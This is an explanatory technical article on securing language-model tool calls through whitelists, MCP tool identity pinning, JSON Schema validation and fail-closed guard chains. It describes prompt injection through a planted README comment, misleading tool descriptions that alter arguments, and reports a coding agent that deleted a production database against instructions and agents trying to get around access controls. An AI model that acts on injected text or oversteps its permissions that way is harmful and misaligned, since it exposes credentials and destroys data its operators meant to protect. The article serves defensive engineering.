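# Guarding language-model tool calls with name whitelists, argument schemas, path containment and fail-closed defaults

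## What a tool call is and what stands between the model and its effects

A tool call is a structured request from a language model, consisting of a tool name and arguments, which other software may execute. A language model by itself only produces text, so it can't open a file or send an email. Developers give it those abilities by writing functions, describing them to the model, and running one whenever the model's output requests it in an agreed format. When a model works this way in a loop, using each result to help choose the next call, developers usually call it an agent.

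The model never accesses the disk or the network directly. A conventional program stands between its output and any effect, and that program can reject a call. How much protection this gives depends on what the program checks before it runs the function.

Take, as a running example, a coding agent on a Linux server with three tools. `read_file` returns the content of a file, `write_file` replaces it, and `run_tests` starts the project's test suite. The project lives in `/srv/agent/work`, the agent's workspace root, meaning the directory within which its file operations should stay. Next to it lies `/srv/agent/work_keys`, which holds the credentials for deploying the software. The agent must never touch that directory. Suppose also that the agent runs under an operating system account with access to both directories, so that the operating system won't stop it. (The two names share their first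 fifteen characters, which will matter for checking paths.)

### From the model's output to the effect

A user asks the agent why the login test fails. The application sends this request to the model together with a definition of each tool: its name, a description in plain language, and an argument schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that the tool accepts. The model's response then contains a block like the following, here in the format of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models:

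```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "read_file",
  "input": { "path": "tests/test_login.py" }
}
```

The `name` field holds the tool and `input` holds the arguments. The `id`, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, serves to match the result to the request later. At this point nothing has happened on the server. The application parses the JSON and hands the call to the dispatcher, the code that receives a proposed tool call and runs the matching function. A minimal dispatcher in Python is very short:

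```python
TOOLS = {
    "read_file": read_file,
    "write_file": write_file,
    "run_tests": run_tests,
}

def dispatch(call):
    function = TOOLS[call["name"]]
    return function(**call["input"])
```

Only the last line has an effect in the world. `read_file` opens the file, and the application sends the content back to the model under the same identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
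  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "def test_login(): ..."
}
```

The model receives the tool's result as further text and produces either another call or an answer for the user. Other providers divide the work the same way but use different field names. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps, and the developer's application executes the code in the third.

This dispatcher works, and many prototypes contain little more. It refuses unknown names only because the dictionary lookup fails, and it checks nothing else. If the model's output contained a path in `/srv/agent/work_keys`, the same two lines would read the credentials and return them to the model without raising an error.

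### The Model Context Protocol

In the example the tools are functions inside the application. Increasingly they come from separate programs, and the usual way to connect these is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 by which applications offer tools to language models. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the current version, gives a figure of close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software libraries. The standard has three roles. The host is the AI application, for instance a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools, such as access to files or to a database. The host creates one client for each server, and the client handles the connection. On a `tools/list` request the server advertises its tools with names, descriptions and schemas, and the host puts the tools of all its servers into a single registry for the model.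 Once the model has picked one, the client sends the call (without the version and client details that every real request also carries):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "tests/test_login.py" }
  }
}
```

Checks can therefore run on either side of the connection, and the standard assigns duties to both. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and handling user consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls. It also requires clients to treat a server's annotations about tool behaviour as untrusted unless they trust the server. Programmers have to meet these obligations themselves because the message format doesn't enforce them, and a server that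 meets none of them can still exchange valid messages.

### Why the arguments are untrusted

A dispatcher should treat the arguments of a tool call as untrusted input, as a careful web application treats form fields, partly because models make mistakes. A model can misremember a path, confuse two directories with similar names, or invent a parameter. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, that a model that misunderstands a tool's parameters can send sensitive data to a public log, even with no attacker involved. Baracaldo (2026) adds in *From Alignment to Access Control*, a review of how developers enforce rules on language-model applications, that a harmless obstacle such as a missing file can lead an agent to take actions nobody asked for, including attempts to get around access controls.

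The other reason is prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads steers it as if it were an instruction. The developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every file the agent has opened all reach the model as text, and models don't reliably distinguish the parts that carry authority from the parts that don't. Suppose an outside contributor adds a comment to a README in the workspace that asks for files from another directory, and the agent opens the README for an unrelated reason. If the model follows the comment, its next `read_file` call contains a path the contributor chose, even though the contributor has no account on the server and never sent it a request.

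In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of adversary, who can't call the tools or tamper with protocol messages and can only influence text that the agent processes. They scanned 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories for flaws in which an argument reaches a shell command, an outgoing web request or a file operation without adequate checks. They found 106 previously unknown flaws and confirmed each one by getting an agent to trigger it through ordinary language. The count is best read as a minimum, because their scanner handles only servers in JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, and they excluded tools whose stated purpose is to run commands. It also isn't an estimate of how often injected text succeeds in practice, because the team refined its prompts over repeated runs with feedback from the server. The confirmed flaws do show that the route from text to argument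 to effect exists in published software.

A tool call doesn't record where its arguments came from. A path the user asked for and a path suggested by a comment in a README can produce identical JSON. A check therefore has to be based on what the call would do rather than on the intention behind it. Providers can force arguments to match a schema, as OpenAI does in its strict mode, but this helps little because a path into `work_keys` is also a valid string.

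### Guards and guard chains

A guard is a deterministic check that allows or refuses a proposed tool call before it runs. It is a function of the tool name $n$, the arguments $a$ and the current state $s$:

$$g(n, a, s) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{refuse}\}$$

The state is everything outside the call that the verdict depends on, such as which files exist, where a symbolic link (a file system entry that redirects to another path) currently leads, and how many calls the agent has already made. Deterministic means that the same name, arguments and state always give the same verdict. A second language model that rates the danger of each call may be useful, but it isn't a guard in this sense, and neither is a person who clicks through approval prompts. Even so, Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary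 and often the only defence in current systems.

A guard chain applies several guards in a fixed order, and all of them must allow the call:

$$G(n, a, s) = \text{allow} \iff g_i(n, a, s) = \text{allow} \text{ for every } i$$

A call must pass every guard in the chain, so an extra guard can only shrink the set of calls that get through. A team can therefore add a rule without rereading the others for loopholes it might open, though the new rule may well block legitimate work. Ten guards on names and types will still pass a bad path if none of them checks paths. The order of the guards makes no difference to the verdict in theory, but it matters in code because later guards rely on earlier ones. For example, a path check depends on earlier checks that the tool takes a path and that the value is a string.

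The dispatcher from above, with a chain in front of it, becomes:

```python
def dispatch(call, state):
    for guard in GUARDS:
        if guard(call["name"], call["input"], state) is not ALLOW:
            return refusal(call["id"])
    function = TOOLS[call["name"]]
    return function(**call["input"])
```

The call runs only if the guard returns `ALLOW`, so a guard that returns nothing, perhaps because of a forgotten return statement, blocks the call. Guards that crash or hang need additional handling. The model receives the refusal as a tool result with an error flag, so an agent that only got a path wrong can correct it and continue.

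The code also separates deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision, as access-control engineers have long done. In the traditional design that Baracaldo recommends for these applications, a policy enforcement point intercepts each request, a policy decision point decides whether to allow it, and the enforcement point carries out the decision. Here the dispatcher is the enforcement point and the guards are the decision point, so the rules can change without changes to the application around them.

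### Rules in the prompt

A much easier alternative is to tell the model in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) never to read or write anything in `/srv/agent/work_keys`. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" policy enforcement. A capable model will probably comply most of the time. But the instruction relies on the same model whose errors it is meant to contain, and the dispatcher will still run the forbidden call if the model produces it.

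Baracaldo's main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. She attributes the loss to relying on a prompt rule when conventional access control was available. She documents this one incident with a screenshot and gives no general failure rate for prompt rules. Even a low failure rate would be a problem, though. A rule that held in 99.9% of the calls that tested it would still fail about once in a thousand, and under prompt injection the failures wouldn't be random, because an attacker can keep rewording the injected text until the model makes the forbidden call. A guard that compares paths returns the same result for the same path, regardless of what text the model has read.

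A guard needs a rule concrete enough to compute, such as "Stay out of `work_keys`", and Baracaldo accepts that many rules aren't. For rules like "Don't flatter the user", she considers imperfect methods, such as adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs, the best available. Many of a coding agent's rules fall in between, such as not weakening a test just to make it pass. A prompt rule is also worth having alongside a guard, because the agent will waste fewer calls on blocked actions if the prompt states the boundary.

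### Two principles from 1975

The basic advice on building such checks is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder on protecting data in multi-user computers, describes protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. It lists eight design principles, two of which bear directly on tool calls.

The first, fail-safe defaults, means that access is denied by default and the mechanism identifies the conditions under which it is allowed. (They credit E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965.) They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block legitimate access, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For the example agent, this means a whitelist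 of the tools it may call, with all other calls refused. It also means that the path guard should allow only paths inside `/srv/agent/work`, rather than refuse only paths inside `/srv/agent/work_keys`. If somebody later creates `/srv/agent/work_backup` and copies the credentials there, the first rule already blocks access to them, while the second would allow it.

Complete mediation requires that every access to every object be checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they were sceptical of reusing an earlier result to save time. For an agent, it means that no route from the model's output to a tool function may bypass the chain of checks. A retry routine that calls `read_file` directly bypasses it, as does a newly added MCP server that the host connects without passing its calls through the same dispatcher. In the current version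 of the protocol, a server can also answer a call by asking for more input, and the client then sends the original call again with the answers attached. That second request must go through the whole chain again. The result of an earlier path check can also be out of date if the path has since become a symbolic link to somewhere else.

Some calls never pass through the application's chain. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search, on its own infrastructure and returns the results within the same response, as its *Tool use with Claude* describes, so the application's dispatcher cannot refuse them. The developer instead decides whether to enable each tool and with what settings. In the example agent, the chain checks the `run_tests` call that starts the test suite, but the test code then opens files without going through the dispatcher.

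## Checking the tool name, and why that alone controls little

It makes sense to check the tool's name first, because how the later guards check the arguments depends on which tool is being called. But developers can easily overrate this check. A whitelist of three tools looks restrictive even when one of them can read every file on the server.

### Matching the name exactly

The guard compares the proposed name, character for character, with a fixed list and refuses everything else. In the example agent, the dispatcher's own `TOOLS` table can serve as that list:

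```python
def check_name(name, arguments, state):
    return ALLOW if name in TOOLS else REFUSE
```

When the name check and the dispatcher use the same table, they can't differ on which tools are allowed. The dispatcher also can't call a function outside the table, so a bug in `check_name` wouldn't expose, for example, a helper function that deletes temporary files. If the dispatcher instead looked names up among all the functions in a Python module, a new tool would work as soon as somebody wrote it. But every helper in the module would be callable too, and only the guard would stop the model from calling them.

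The guard should match tool names exactly. Names are case-sensitive under the Model Context Protocol, so `getUser` and `getuser` can be two different tools, and a guard that lower-cases names before comparing them could let through a tool that nobody has reviewed. Patterns can do the same. The pattern `read_*` matches `read_file` but also any `read_secrets` added later, and a regular expression that only searches for `read_file` also accepts `read_file_as_admin`.

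The Model Context Protocol standard recommends that tool names contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, and the *tool_name_validation* module in its official Python library checks names against that rule. Servers may not follow this recommendation, but exact matching still rejects a name with a lookalike letter from another alphabet, because it differs from the name on the whitelist. If the model writes `readFile` by mistake, the refusal can list the permitted names, so the mistake adds only one extra call.

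The lookup has to use the current table. A model can still call a tool that has been removed from the list it sees, because the name may still appear earlier in the conversation. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested this on four AI applications that act as MCP hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline). None of them checked whether the named tool was still available, so they tried to run tools whose server the user had already removed. The calls failed, but the error message could lead the model to pick a wrong tool next.

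A company can also apply such a list outside the agent. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, requests over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header since the July 2026 version of the standard, so a gateway between client and server can filter by name without reading the arguments. This makes it easy to use one list for all of a company's agents, but a gateway that reads only this header can't distinguish a call for a test file from a call for the deployment keys.

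### Reach

The reach of a guard chain is the set of effects that the calls it allows can produce. Let $P$ be the set of permitted names, $A_n$ the set of arguments that the later guards accept for tool $n$, and $E(n, a)$ the effects of running $n$ with arguments $a$. Then

$$R = \bigcup_{n \in P} \; \bigcup_{a \in A_n} E(n, a)$$

The whitelist determines $P$ but does not affect $A_n$. If no later guard checks the arguments, $A_n$ contains everything the function can process, and allowing a single name can permit a huge set of effects.

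Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the example agent's process can read 400,000 files on its server and that 200 of them lie in the workspace. The files the agent can open through `read_file` then depend on the guards as follows:

| Guards in place | Files that `read_file` can open |
|---|---|
| None | 400,000 |
| Name whitelist that includes `read_file` | 400,000 |
| The same, plus a check that the path is a string | 400,000 |
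| The same, plus path containment | 200 |
| Name whitelist without `read_file` | 0 |

Path containment requires the resolved path to be the workspace root or lie beneath it, which cuts the read tool's reach by a factor of 2,000. The name check can only allow the tool with its full reach or block it entirely. A coding agent has to read code, so the whitelist must allow the tool, and it then does nothing to keep the agent out of `/srv/agent/work_keys`.

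The number of files is a crude measure of the danger. Most of the other 399,800 are probably system libraries and documentation that nobody minds the agent reading, and a handful of credentials account for most of the danger. But the name check doesn't distinguish the credentials from the harmless files either.

A name check removes whole functions. If `delete_file` isn't on the list, the agent can't call it with any arguments, and nobody has to work out which paths would be safe to delete. The whitelist is worth having mainly because it leaves fewer arguments for the later guards to check, which matters most when a host collects tools from many places. Suppose a host connects to five servers with 20 tools each, and every tool takes three arguments. Permitting every tool leaves the team 300 arguments to analyse. Permitting only four reduces that to 12, which the team can realistically check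 with care.

### Tools that run commands

A whitelist restricts almost nothing once it includes a tool that passes commands to the operating system's shell. If a tool `run_command` takes one string argument and the chain accepts any string, the tool can do everything the agent's account can do on the server, such as deleting files, starting programs and opening network connections. A whitelist with only `run_command` on it therefore allows as much as one that also lists 50 file and network tools running under the same account. Adding `run_command` to the example agent would make 400,000 files readable again, even though the path guard on `read_file` would still work.

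A team can leave the tool out, or replace it with narrow tools that each start one fixed program. (The argument checks cover the safe handling of command arguments.) Narrow tools can still be dangerous in combination. `run_tests` takes no arguments, but it executes the test code in the workspace, which `write_file` can change. Together the two tools come close to a shell, even though neither has a suspicious name. The effects in the formula therefore have to include what a call can do after earlier calls have changed the files it depends on.

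Shell tools are easy to find on the public internet. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including certificate logs and package registries, for publicly reachable MCP servers. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, with 687 tool instances that advertised shell execution and required no authentication.

That figure counts tools, and one server can offer several. Padilla identified them from names such as `run_command` and `exec`, along with descriptions and schemas, and hasn't yet measured the scanner's precision against labelled cases. The count could therefore miss a shell tool with an innocent name or include a harmless tool called `exec`. The scans also exclude servers that run locally on a user's machine, which may be the majority. The population changes fast too. Of the 464 servers that responded on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. The study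 supports the claim that public servers openly offered hundreds of such tools that month, but it can't show how common they are among all MCP servers.

Authentication is also separate from the whitelist. It stops callers without credentials from using the tool directly, but an agent with valid credentials and `run_command` on its whitelist can still do anything the account is permitted to do.

### One name, several tools

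When tools are functions inside the application, a name at least identifies a specific piece of code. With MCP it often doesn't, because names only need to be unique within one server. Model Context Protocol warns that names can collide when a host combines several servers, and recommends prefixing each name with a server identifier. It advises against using a server's self-reported name as the prefix, since two servers can report the same one.

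Li and Gao found that one host, Cursor, added the prefix and then ignored it. They set up two servers that both offered a tool called `send_email` and compared the model's output in OpenAI's logs with what Cursor ran. Cursor showed the model two distinct names, but whichever the model chose, it ran the tool that came first in its list, which followed the order of the configuration file. Li and Gao call this tool confusion, and they report it only for Cursor. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. That seems too mild if anybody relies on the name for permissions, because a guard could approve one server's tool while the host runs the other's. The fix is to use the same full key, server and tool together, for both the check and the call.

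The hosts mostly didn't verify arguments either. When Li and Gao put misleading instructions into the description of one tool, models changed the arguments they sent to a different, legitimate tool. Cursor, Windsurf and Cline ran the altered calls in most settings. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked them, but in some cases it displayed a refusal and ran the call anyway. Li and Gao repeated each experiment only five times per pair of host and model, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claim only that the problem can occur and don't estimate a general success rate. A name whitelist would still allow such a call, because the tool that runs is the approved one and the tool with the misleading description never has to run.

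The second, much larger part of the same study covers 67,057 servers that Li and Gao collected from six public registries in June and July 2025. They downloaded code from the four registries that mostly link to servers hosted elsewhere, and scanned it using standard rules for dangerous patterns, such as an argument that reaches a function for executing code. The scanner flagged 833 servers. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the 377 flagged servers from one registry by hand and confirmed 37, so the flags are fairly reliable for that registry.

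Dividing 833 by 67,057 would be wrong, though, because the scan covered only part of the collection. The 833 is also the sum of four registries' counts, so a server listed in two of them may be counted twice. And a registry entry isn't necessarily a working server. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) filtered placeholders, inactive forks and projects without executable code out of 17,630 marketplace entries, and only about half remained. The confirmed cases do establish that the flaw is in the tools themselves, so the dangerous argument would still get through if a team put any of these tools on an exact-match whitelist.

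Server names are no more reliable than tool names. In npm, a large JavaScript package registry, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an affix such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of these packages are presumably independent projects that chose the same obvious name, but someone who approves one from memory can easily install another.

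### The same name after approval

A tool can change after it has been correctly identified. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the standard lets a server's tool list change over time and gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool is still the one they approved. Automatic updates make such changes routine. Li and Gao note that a common command for starting local servers fetches the newest release every time it runs if the configuration specifies the latest version.

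Cursor had a similar fault. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a record in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, versions up to 1.2.4 kept trusting an approved MCP entry after someone had changed its configuration, for instance in a shared repository. According to Check Point Research, this happened because Cursor tied its trust to the entry's name and didn't check whether the command or its arguments had changed. Version 1.3 fixed the fault.

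In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often servers change under a stable name, using all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. For the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, software packages and network addresses of each version with those of the next. At least one of these had changed in 51.1% of the 8,900. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. The remote address had moved to a different host for 370 servers.

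These percentages are less alarming than they sound. Most of the silent changes are rewritten descriptions, and even a corrected typo counts as one. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious and expects most to be ordinary migrations. The 51.1% is a share of only the servers with several versions, and it equals about 21% of the whole registry. But the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so if a server changed what `read_file` does or which arguments it takes, these numbers wouldn't include the change unless something else changed too. The census is good evidence that names in the registry are unstable, but it doesn't show how often the tools themselves change.

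### Binding the permission to more than a name

The remedy is to approve a specific tool: this definition, in this version, from this server. The guard then compares all of that with what the host currently has:

```python
def fingerprint(definition):
    text = json.dumps(definition, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def check_identity(name, arguments, state):
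    approved = APPROVED.get(name)
    tool = state.registry.get(name)
    if approved is None or tool is None:
        return REFUSE
    current = (tool.server, tool.version, fingerprint(tool.definition))
    return ALLOW if current == approved else REFUSE
```

Here `name` is the prefixed name the host assigned, and the host must reject a second tool that would get the same name. The hash is a short value computed from the definition, and in practice any edit to the definition changes it. The hash should cover the description as well as the schema, because the description influences which arguments the model sends. The dispatcher must then send the call over the connection stored in the same registry entry, or tool confusion becomes possible again.

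The server's identity has to come from something the server can't simply declare. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) describes a control that checked local servers only by their ID, which GitHub called a known limitation. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a mechanism that matches local servers by their exact command and arguments, and remote servers by their URL in a standard form. Administrators can still match by name, but GitHub says this isn't a security control, since users can rename servers. URL entries may contain wildcards, so an administrator can still write one that is far too broad. GitHub also keeps the older registry-based enforcement, but warns that users can bypass it by editing configuration files.

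*ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension of MCP, specifies how to check a tool's version and definition. The provider signs each tool definition, and the client verifies the signature. If the version matches the approved one, the client compares the definition's hash with the stored hash and rejects the tool if they differ. If the version is new, the user must approve the tool again. Until registries or servers support signatures, a client can store the values it saw at the first approval and report any change. Kraishan recommends this for the addresses of remote servers and the hashes of packages.

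Among servers that changed, the median gap between changed versions was one day, so a user who follows every release of an active server would soon approve new versions without reading them. Staying on a reviewed version and upgrading at intervals is more realistic, but it delays security fixes.

A hash of the definition also doesn't cover the code that runs. The client can pin the package for a local server, but it sees only what a remote server sends, and the operator can replace the code behind an unchanged definition at any time. Even a signed and pinned package may misuse data, because a signature proves where a release came from but not what the code does with the data it receives (*Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, 2026). A `read_file` tool that passes all these comparisons still accepts any string as its path.

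## Validating the arguments against a schema

After the name check has identified the tool, the next guard can compare the call's arguments with that tool's schema. But unlike a whitelist, a schema accepts whatever it doesn't rule out. Listing three text fields in a schema doesn't make any of them required, and it doesn't prevent a call from including a fourth.

Most tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, a JSON-based language for describing JSON data. MCP schemas use version 2020-12 by default, and MCP's previous revision already required every implementation to support that version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, has begun turning the language into a formal standard. In the August draft, *JSON Schema*, Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) warn implementers not to adopt it yet in place of established versions.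 But the draft began as little more than an edit of 2020-12, according to a post from the language's maintainers (JSON Schema, 2026), so it is still a useful guide to the existing rules.

### Tightening the schema for `write_file`

Suppose the example agent's `write_file` gains a `mode` argument, so that the agent can add to a file as well as replace it. The function now begins like this:

```python
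def write_file(path, content="", mode="replace", root="/srv/agent/work"):
```

Its author added `root` so that the function's own tests could write to a temporary directory, and never meant the model to use it. A first schema might be:

```json
{
  "properties": {
    "path": { "type": "string" },
    "content": { "type": "string" },
    "mode": { "type": "string" }
  }
}
```

It appears to demand three strings, but the number 42 and an empty object both satisfy it. A tighter version is:

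```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["path", "content", "mode"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "path": {
      "type": "string",
      "maxLength": 200,
      "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9_][A-Za-z0-9_./-]*$",
      "not": { "pattern": "\n" }
    },
    "content": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 100000 },
    "mode": { "enum": ["replace", "append"] }
  }
}
```

Each new line closes a gap in the loose version:

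| New line | What the loose schema accepted | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| `type: object` | A number or a list | The dispatcher crashes when it unpacks the arguments |
| `required` | A call with only a path | `content` defaults to an empty string and the file loses its text |
| `additionalProperties: false` | A `root` field | The function writes outside the workspace |
| `enum` | `"Append"` with a capital A | Code that tests only for `"append"` replaces the file instead |
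| `maxLength` | Several gigabytes of text | The disk fills up |
| `pattern` and `not` | Line breaks, null characters, a leading hyphen | Other programs misread the file name |

The `root` row is the most serious because the dispatcher passes every field it receives to the function. With the loose schema, the model could change the workspace root by passing a `root` argument, even though the tool's author never advertised that parameter.

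The guard itself is short. This version uses `jsonschema`, a common Python library:

```python
VALIDATORS = {
    name: Draft202012Validator(schema) for name, schema in SCHEMAS.items()
}

def check_schema(name, arguments, state):
    validator = VALIDATORS.get(name)
    if validator is None:
        return REFUSE
    return ALLOW if validator.is_valid(arguments) else REFUSE
```

If somebody adds a tool and forgets its schema, the guard refuses every call to it.

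### What JSON Schema permits by default

The loose schema accepts the number 42 because most keywords constrain only one type of value. `properties` applies only to objects, so a number passes it automatically. Dusseault and colleagues explain that this makes it easy to describe a field that may hold either a short string or null, since a length limit doesn't affect null. But a limit is weak if the schema doesn't also specify a type. If a schema gives a `count` field a `maximum` of 50 and no type, the string `"5000"` passes, and a function that converts its argument to an integer will then use 5,000.

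Field names have a similar gap. `properties` checks a field only if its name appears in both the schema and the input, so in the loose schema, the rules for `path` don't apply to a field called `Path`. JSON Schema treats `Path` as an extra field, and the JSON Schema guide confirms that extra fields are allowed by default. Model Context Protocol recommends `additionalProperties: false` for tools without parameters, which suits `run_tests`. Its sample schemas for tools with parameters, such as a weather lookup and an SQL query, omit that line, so a developer who copies them gets tools that accept any extra field.

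`additionalProperties: false` applies only to the object it appears in, so an object nested inside the arguments needs its own copy. When a schema combines several parts with `allOf`, `additionalProperties` in one part ignores the fields declared in the others, and two strict parts can reject each other's fields. JSON Schema 2020-12 has `unevaluatedProperties` for this case. Setting it to `false` rejects only the fields that no successful part has covered.

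Model Context Protocol (2026), the list of changes in the July 2026 revision, confirms that tool schemas may now use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword. But a schema can still declare an older version, such as draft-07, which has no `unevaluatedProperties`. Validators must ignore keywords they don't recognise, so under draft-07 the line `"unevaluatedProperties": false` doesn't forbid extra fields and produces no error.

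A spelling mistake has the same result. `maxlength` with a small l isn't a keyword, so most validators ignore it and accept text of any length. Ajv, a popular validator for JavaScript, refuses to load schemas with unknown keywords unless the developer turns that check off. The Python library above doesn't warn about them. The simplest remedy is to write a test call for each line of the schema, which only that line should reject, and to run these calls whenever the schema changes.

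Developers also easily misread the `default` keyword, which documents a value but doesn't insert it. If the schema documents `"append"` as the default for an optional `mode` while the function uses `"replace"`, a model that follows the schema and omits the field will overwrite the file instead of appending to it. Making the field required avoids the problem.

### Patterns, lengths and formats

A pattern in JSON Schema is a regular expression that only has to match somewhere in the string. Dusseault and colleagues give the example of `es`, which matches "expression". A pattern such as `[a-z]+` therefore accepts any string that contains at least one lower-case letter. The caret and dollar sign in the tighter schema tie the match to the beginning and end of the string.

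The specification recommends JavaScript's regular expressions, in which the dollar sign matches only at the very end of the text. Python's `jsonschema` library uses Python's own engine, in which the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so a path ending in a line break would pass the anchored pattern. Linux permits such names, so the agent could create a file that looks identical to another in a directory listing, and a script that reads file names line by line would misread it. The schema's `not` line rejects these paths in both languages because its pattern is deliberately unanchored and finds a line break anywhere.

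*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022), the 2020-12 specification for these keywords, says that a JSON string may contain the null character, whether or not the programming language can handle it. Software written in C treats that character as the end of a string, so it may open a shorter path than the one the guard checked. The pattern for `path` therefore excludes the null character.

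Length limits count characters, and a character can take up to four bytes in UTF-8, so 100,000 characters of content can occupy 400,000 bytes on disk. A length limit also may not prevent a slow pattern check, because some regular expressions take an extremely long time on certain inputs and a validator may test the pattern before the length. Capping the size of the whole message before parsing it is more dependable.

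Developers probably overrate `format` most. In JSON Schema 2020-12, it is by default only an annotation, meaning information for the application that doesn't affect the verdict, so a field with `"format": "uri"` can pass validation without containing a URI. Wright and colleagues require validators to leave enforcement off unless somebody enables it, and even then a validator may accept every value. They recommend that the application check formats itself. Even full enforcement would cover only syntax, so it would accept the address of an internal database server if that address were a valid URI.

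### Running the object that passed the check

These rules protect the tool only if it uses the same values that the guard checked. The specification forbids keywords from changing the input, but many validation libraries can change it. Ajv has options that convert types, fill in defaults and delete extra fields. Pydantic, a Python library that many tool frameworks use, converts types by default where it can.

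A model may call a tool with the string `"false"` in the true-or-false field `overwrite`. A guard based on Pydantic converts the string to the value false and allows the call because, with that value, it wouldn't overwrite anything. If the dispatcher then passes on the original arguments, the function receives a non-empty string, which Python treats as true, and overwrites the file. Neither component has a bug on its own. To prevent this, the team can turn conversion off, as Pydantic's strict mode does, or run the tool with the converted object.

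Duplicate field names cause a similar split. The JSON standard only recommends that names be unique, and Dusseault and colleagues leave the behaviour undefined if an object contains the same name twice. Python's standard parser keeps the last value, while other parsers keep the first or report an error. If one program parses the text once and uses the result for both the check and the call, the guard checks the same value that the call uses. But if a gateway parses and approves the message, then forwards the original text to a server with a different parser, the gateway may approve one path while the server opens another.

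Python's parser can reject duplicates with a small function:

```python
def unique_fields(pairs):
    result = {}
    for key, value in pairs:
        if key in result:
            raise ValueError("duplicate field")
        result[key] = value
    return result

arguments = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=unique_fields)
```

The parser has to check for duplicate keys, because the duplicates are gone by the time a schema validator receives the object. A gateway should also forward JSON generated from the validated object, rather than the text it received.

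A guard and a tool can also read the same large integer differently. JSON sets no limit on the size of numbers, but JavaScript stores ordinary numbers with 53 bits of precision and reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. A guard in JavaScript could therefore check the permissions for one record while a Python tool deletes the record with the next ID. Setting `maximum` to 9007199254740991 and `minimum` to -9007199254740991 on such fields prevents this mismatch. The Model Context Protocol sets the same range for integers that a client copies into HTTP headers.

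A server can mark a parameter, such as the region where a database query should run, and the client then repeats its value in one of those headers, as it does with the tool's name. The gateway may check the header while the tool uses the body, so the server should compare the two values and refuse the call if they differ.

The dispatcher should parse the arguments once, make any conversions before the first guard runs, and leave the parsed object unchanged after that. A guard that fills in a missing field partway through the chain changes the arguments after earlier guards have approved them.

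### Constrained output and enforcement

The general name for schema-forcing modes such as OpenAI's strict mode is constrained output. A language model writes its output in small units called tokens, each of which it draws from a probability distribution. The provider sets the probability of every token that would make the schema unsatisfiable to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,v(t)}{\sum_u p(u)\,v(u)}$$

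Here $p(t)$ is the model's original probability for token $t$, and $v(t)$ is 1 if the output can still become a valid object after $t$ and 0 otherwise.

This prevents many malformed calls, and strict mode has a useful side effect, since OpenAI requires `additionalProperties: false` and a complete `required` list before it will accept a schema. But it can also turn an obvious mistake into a plausible one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model wants to insert a line at the top of a file and gives `prepend` a probability of 90% for the `mode` field, `append` 6% and `replace` 4%. After rescaling, `append` has 60% and `replace` 40%. The call is now certain to fit the schema, and it has a 40% chance of replacing the file. Without the constraint, the validator would usually have received `prepend` and refused it, and the model could have read the error and chosen another approach. (A model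 that has seen the permitted values will rarely prefer a different one this strongly.)

Constrained output can't replace a check at the dispatcher. It runs on the provider's machines, usually supports only part of JSON Schema, and doesn't guarantee a complete object if the response reaches its length limit. Relying on it is even less justified for an MCP server, which can't detect whether a call came from a constrained model, an unconstrained one or a script. Teams should use both if they can, with constrained output to reduce wasted calls and the validator to determine which calls run.

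The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required servers to validate inputs since its first version in 2024. That version listed invalid arguments among protocol errors, which a client doesn't necessarily show to the model. The MCP tools page now classes input validation failures as tool execution errors and advises clients to pass these to the model so it can correct itself. A refusal such as "`mode` must be `replace` or `append`" is therefore more useful than "invalid request".

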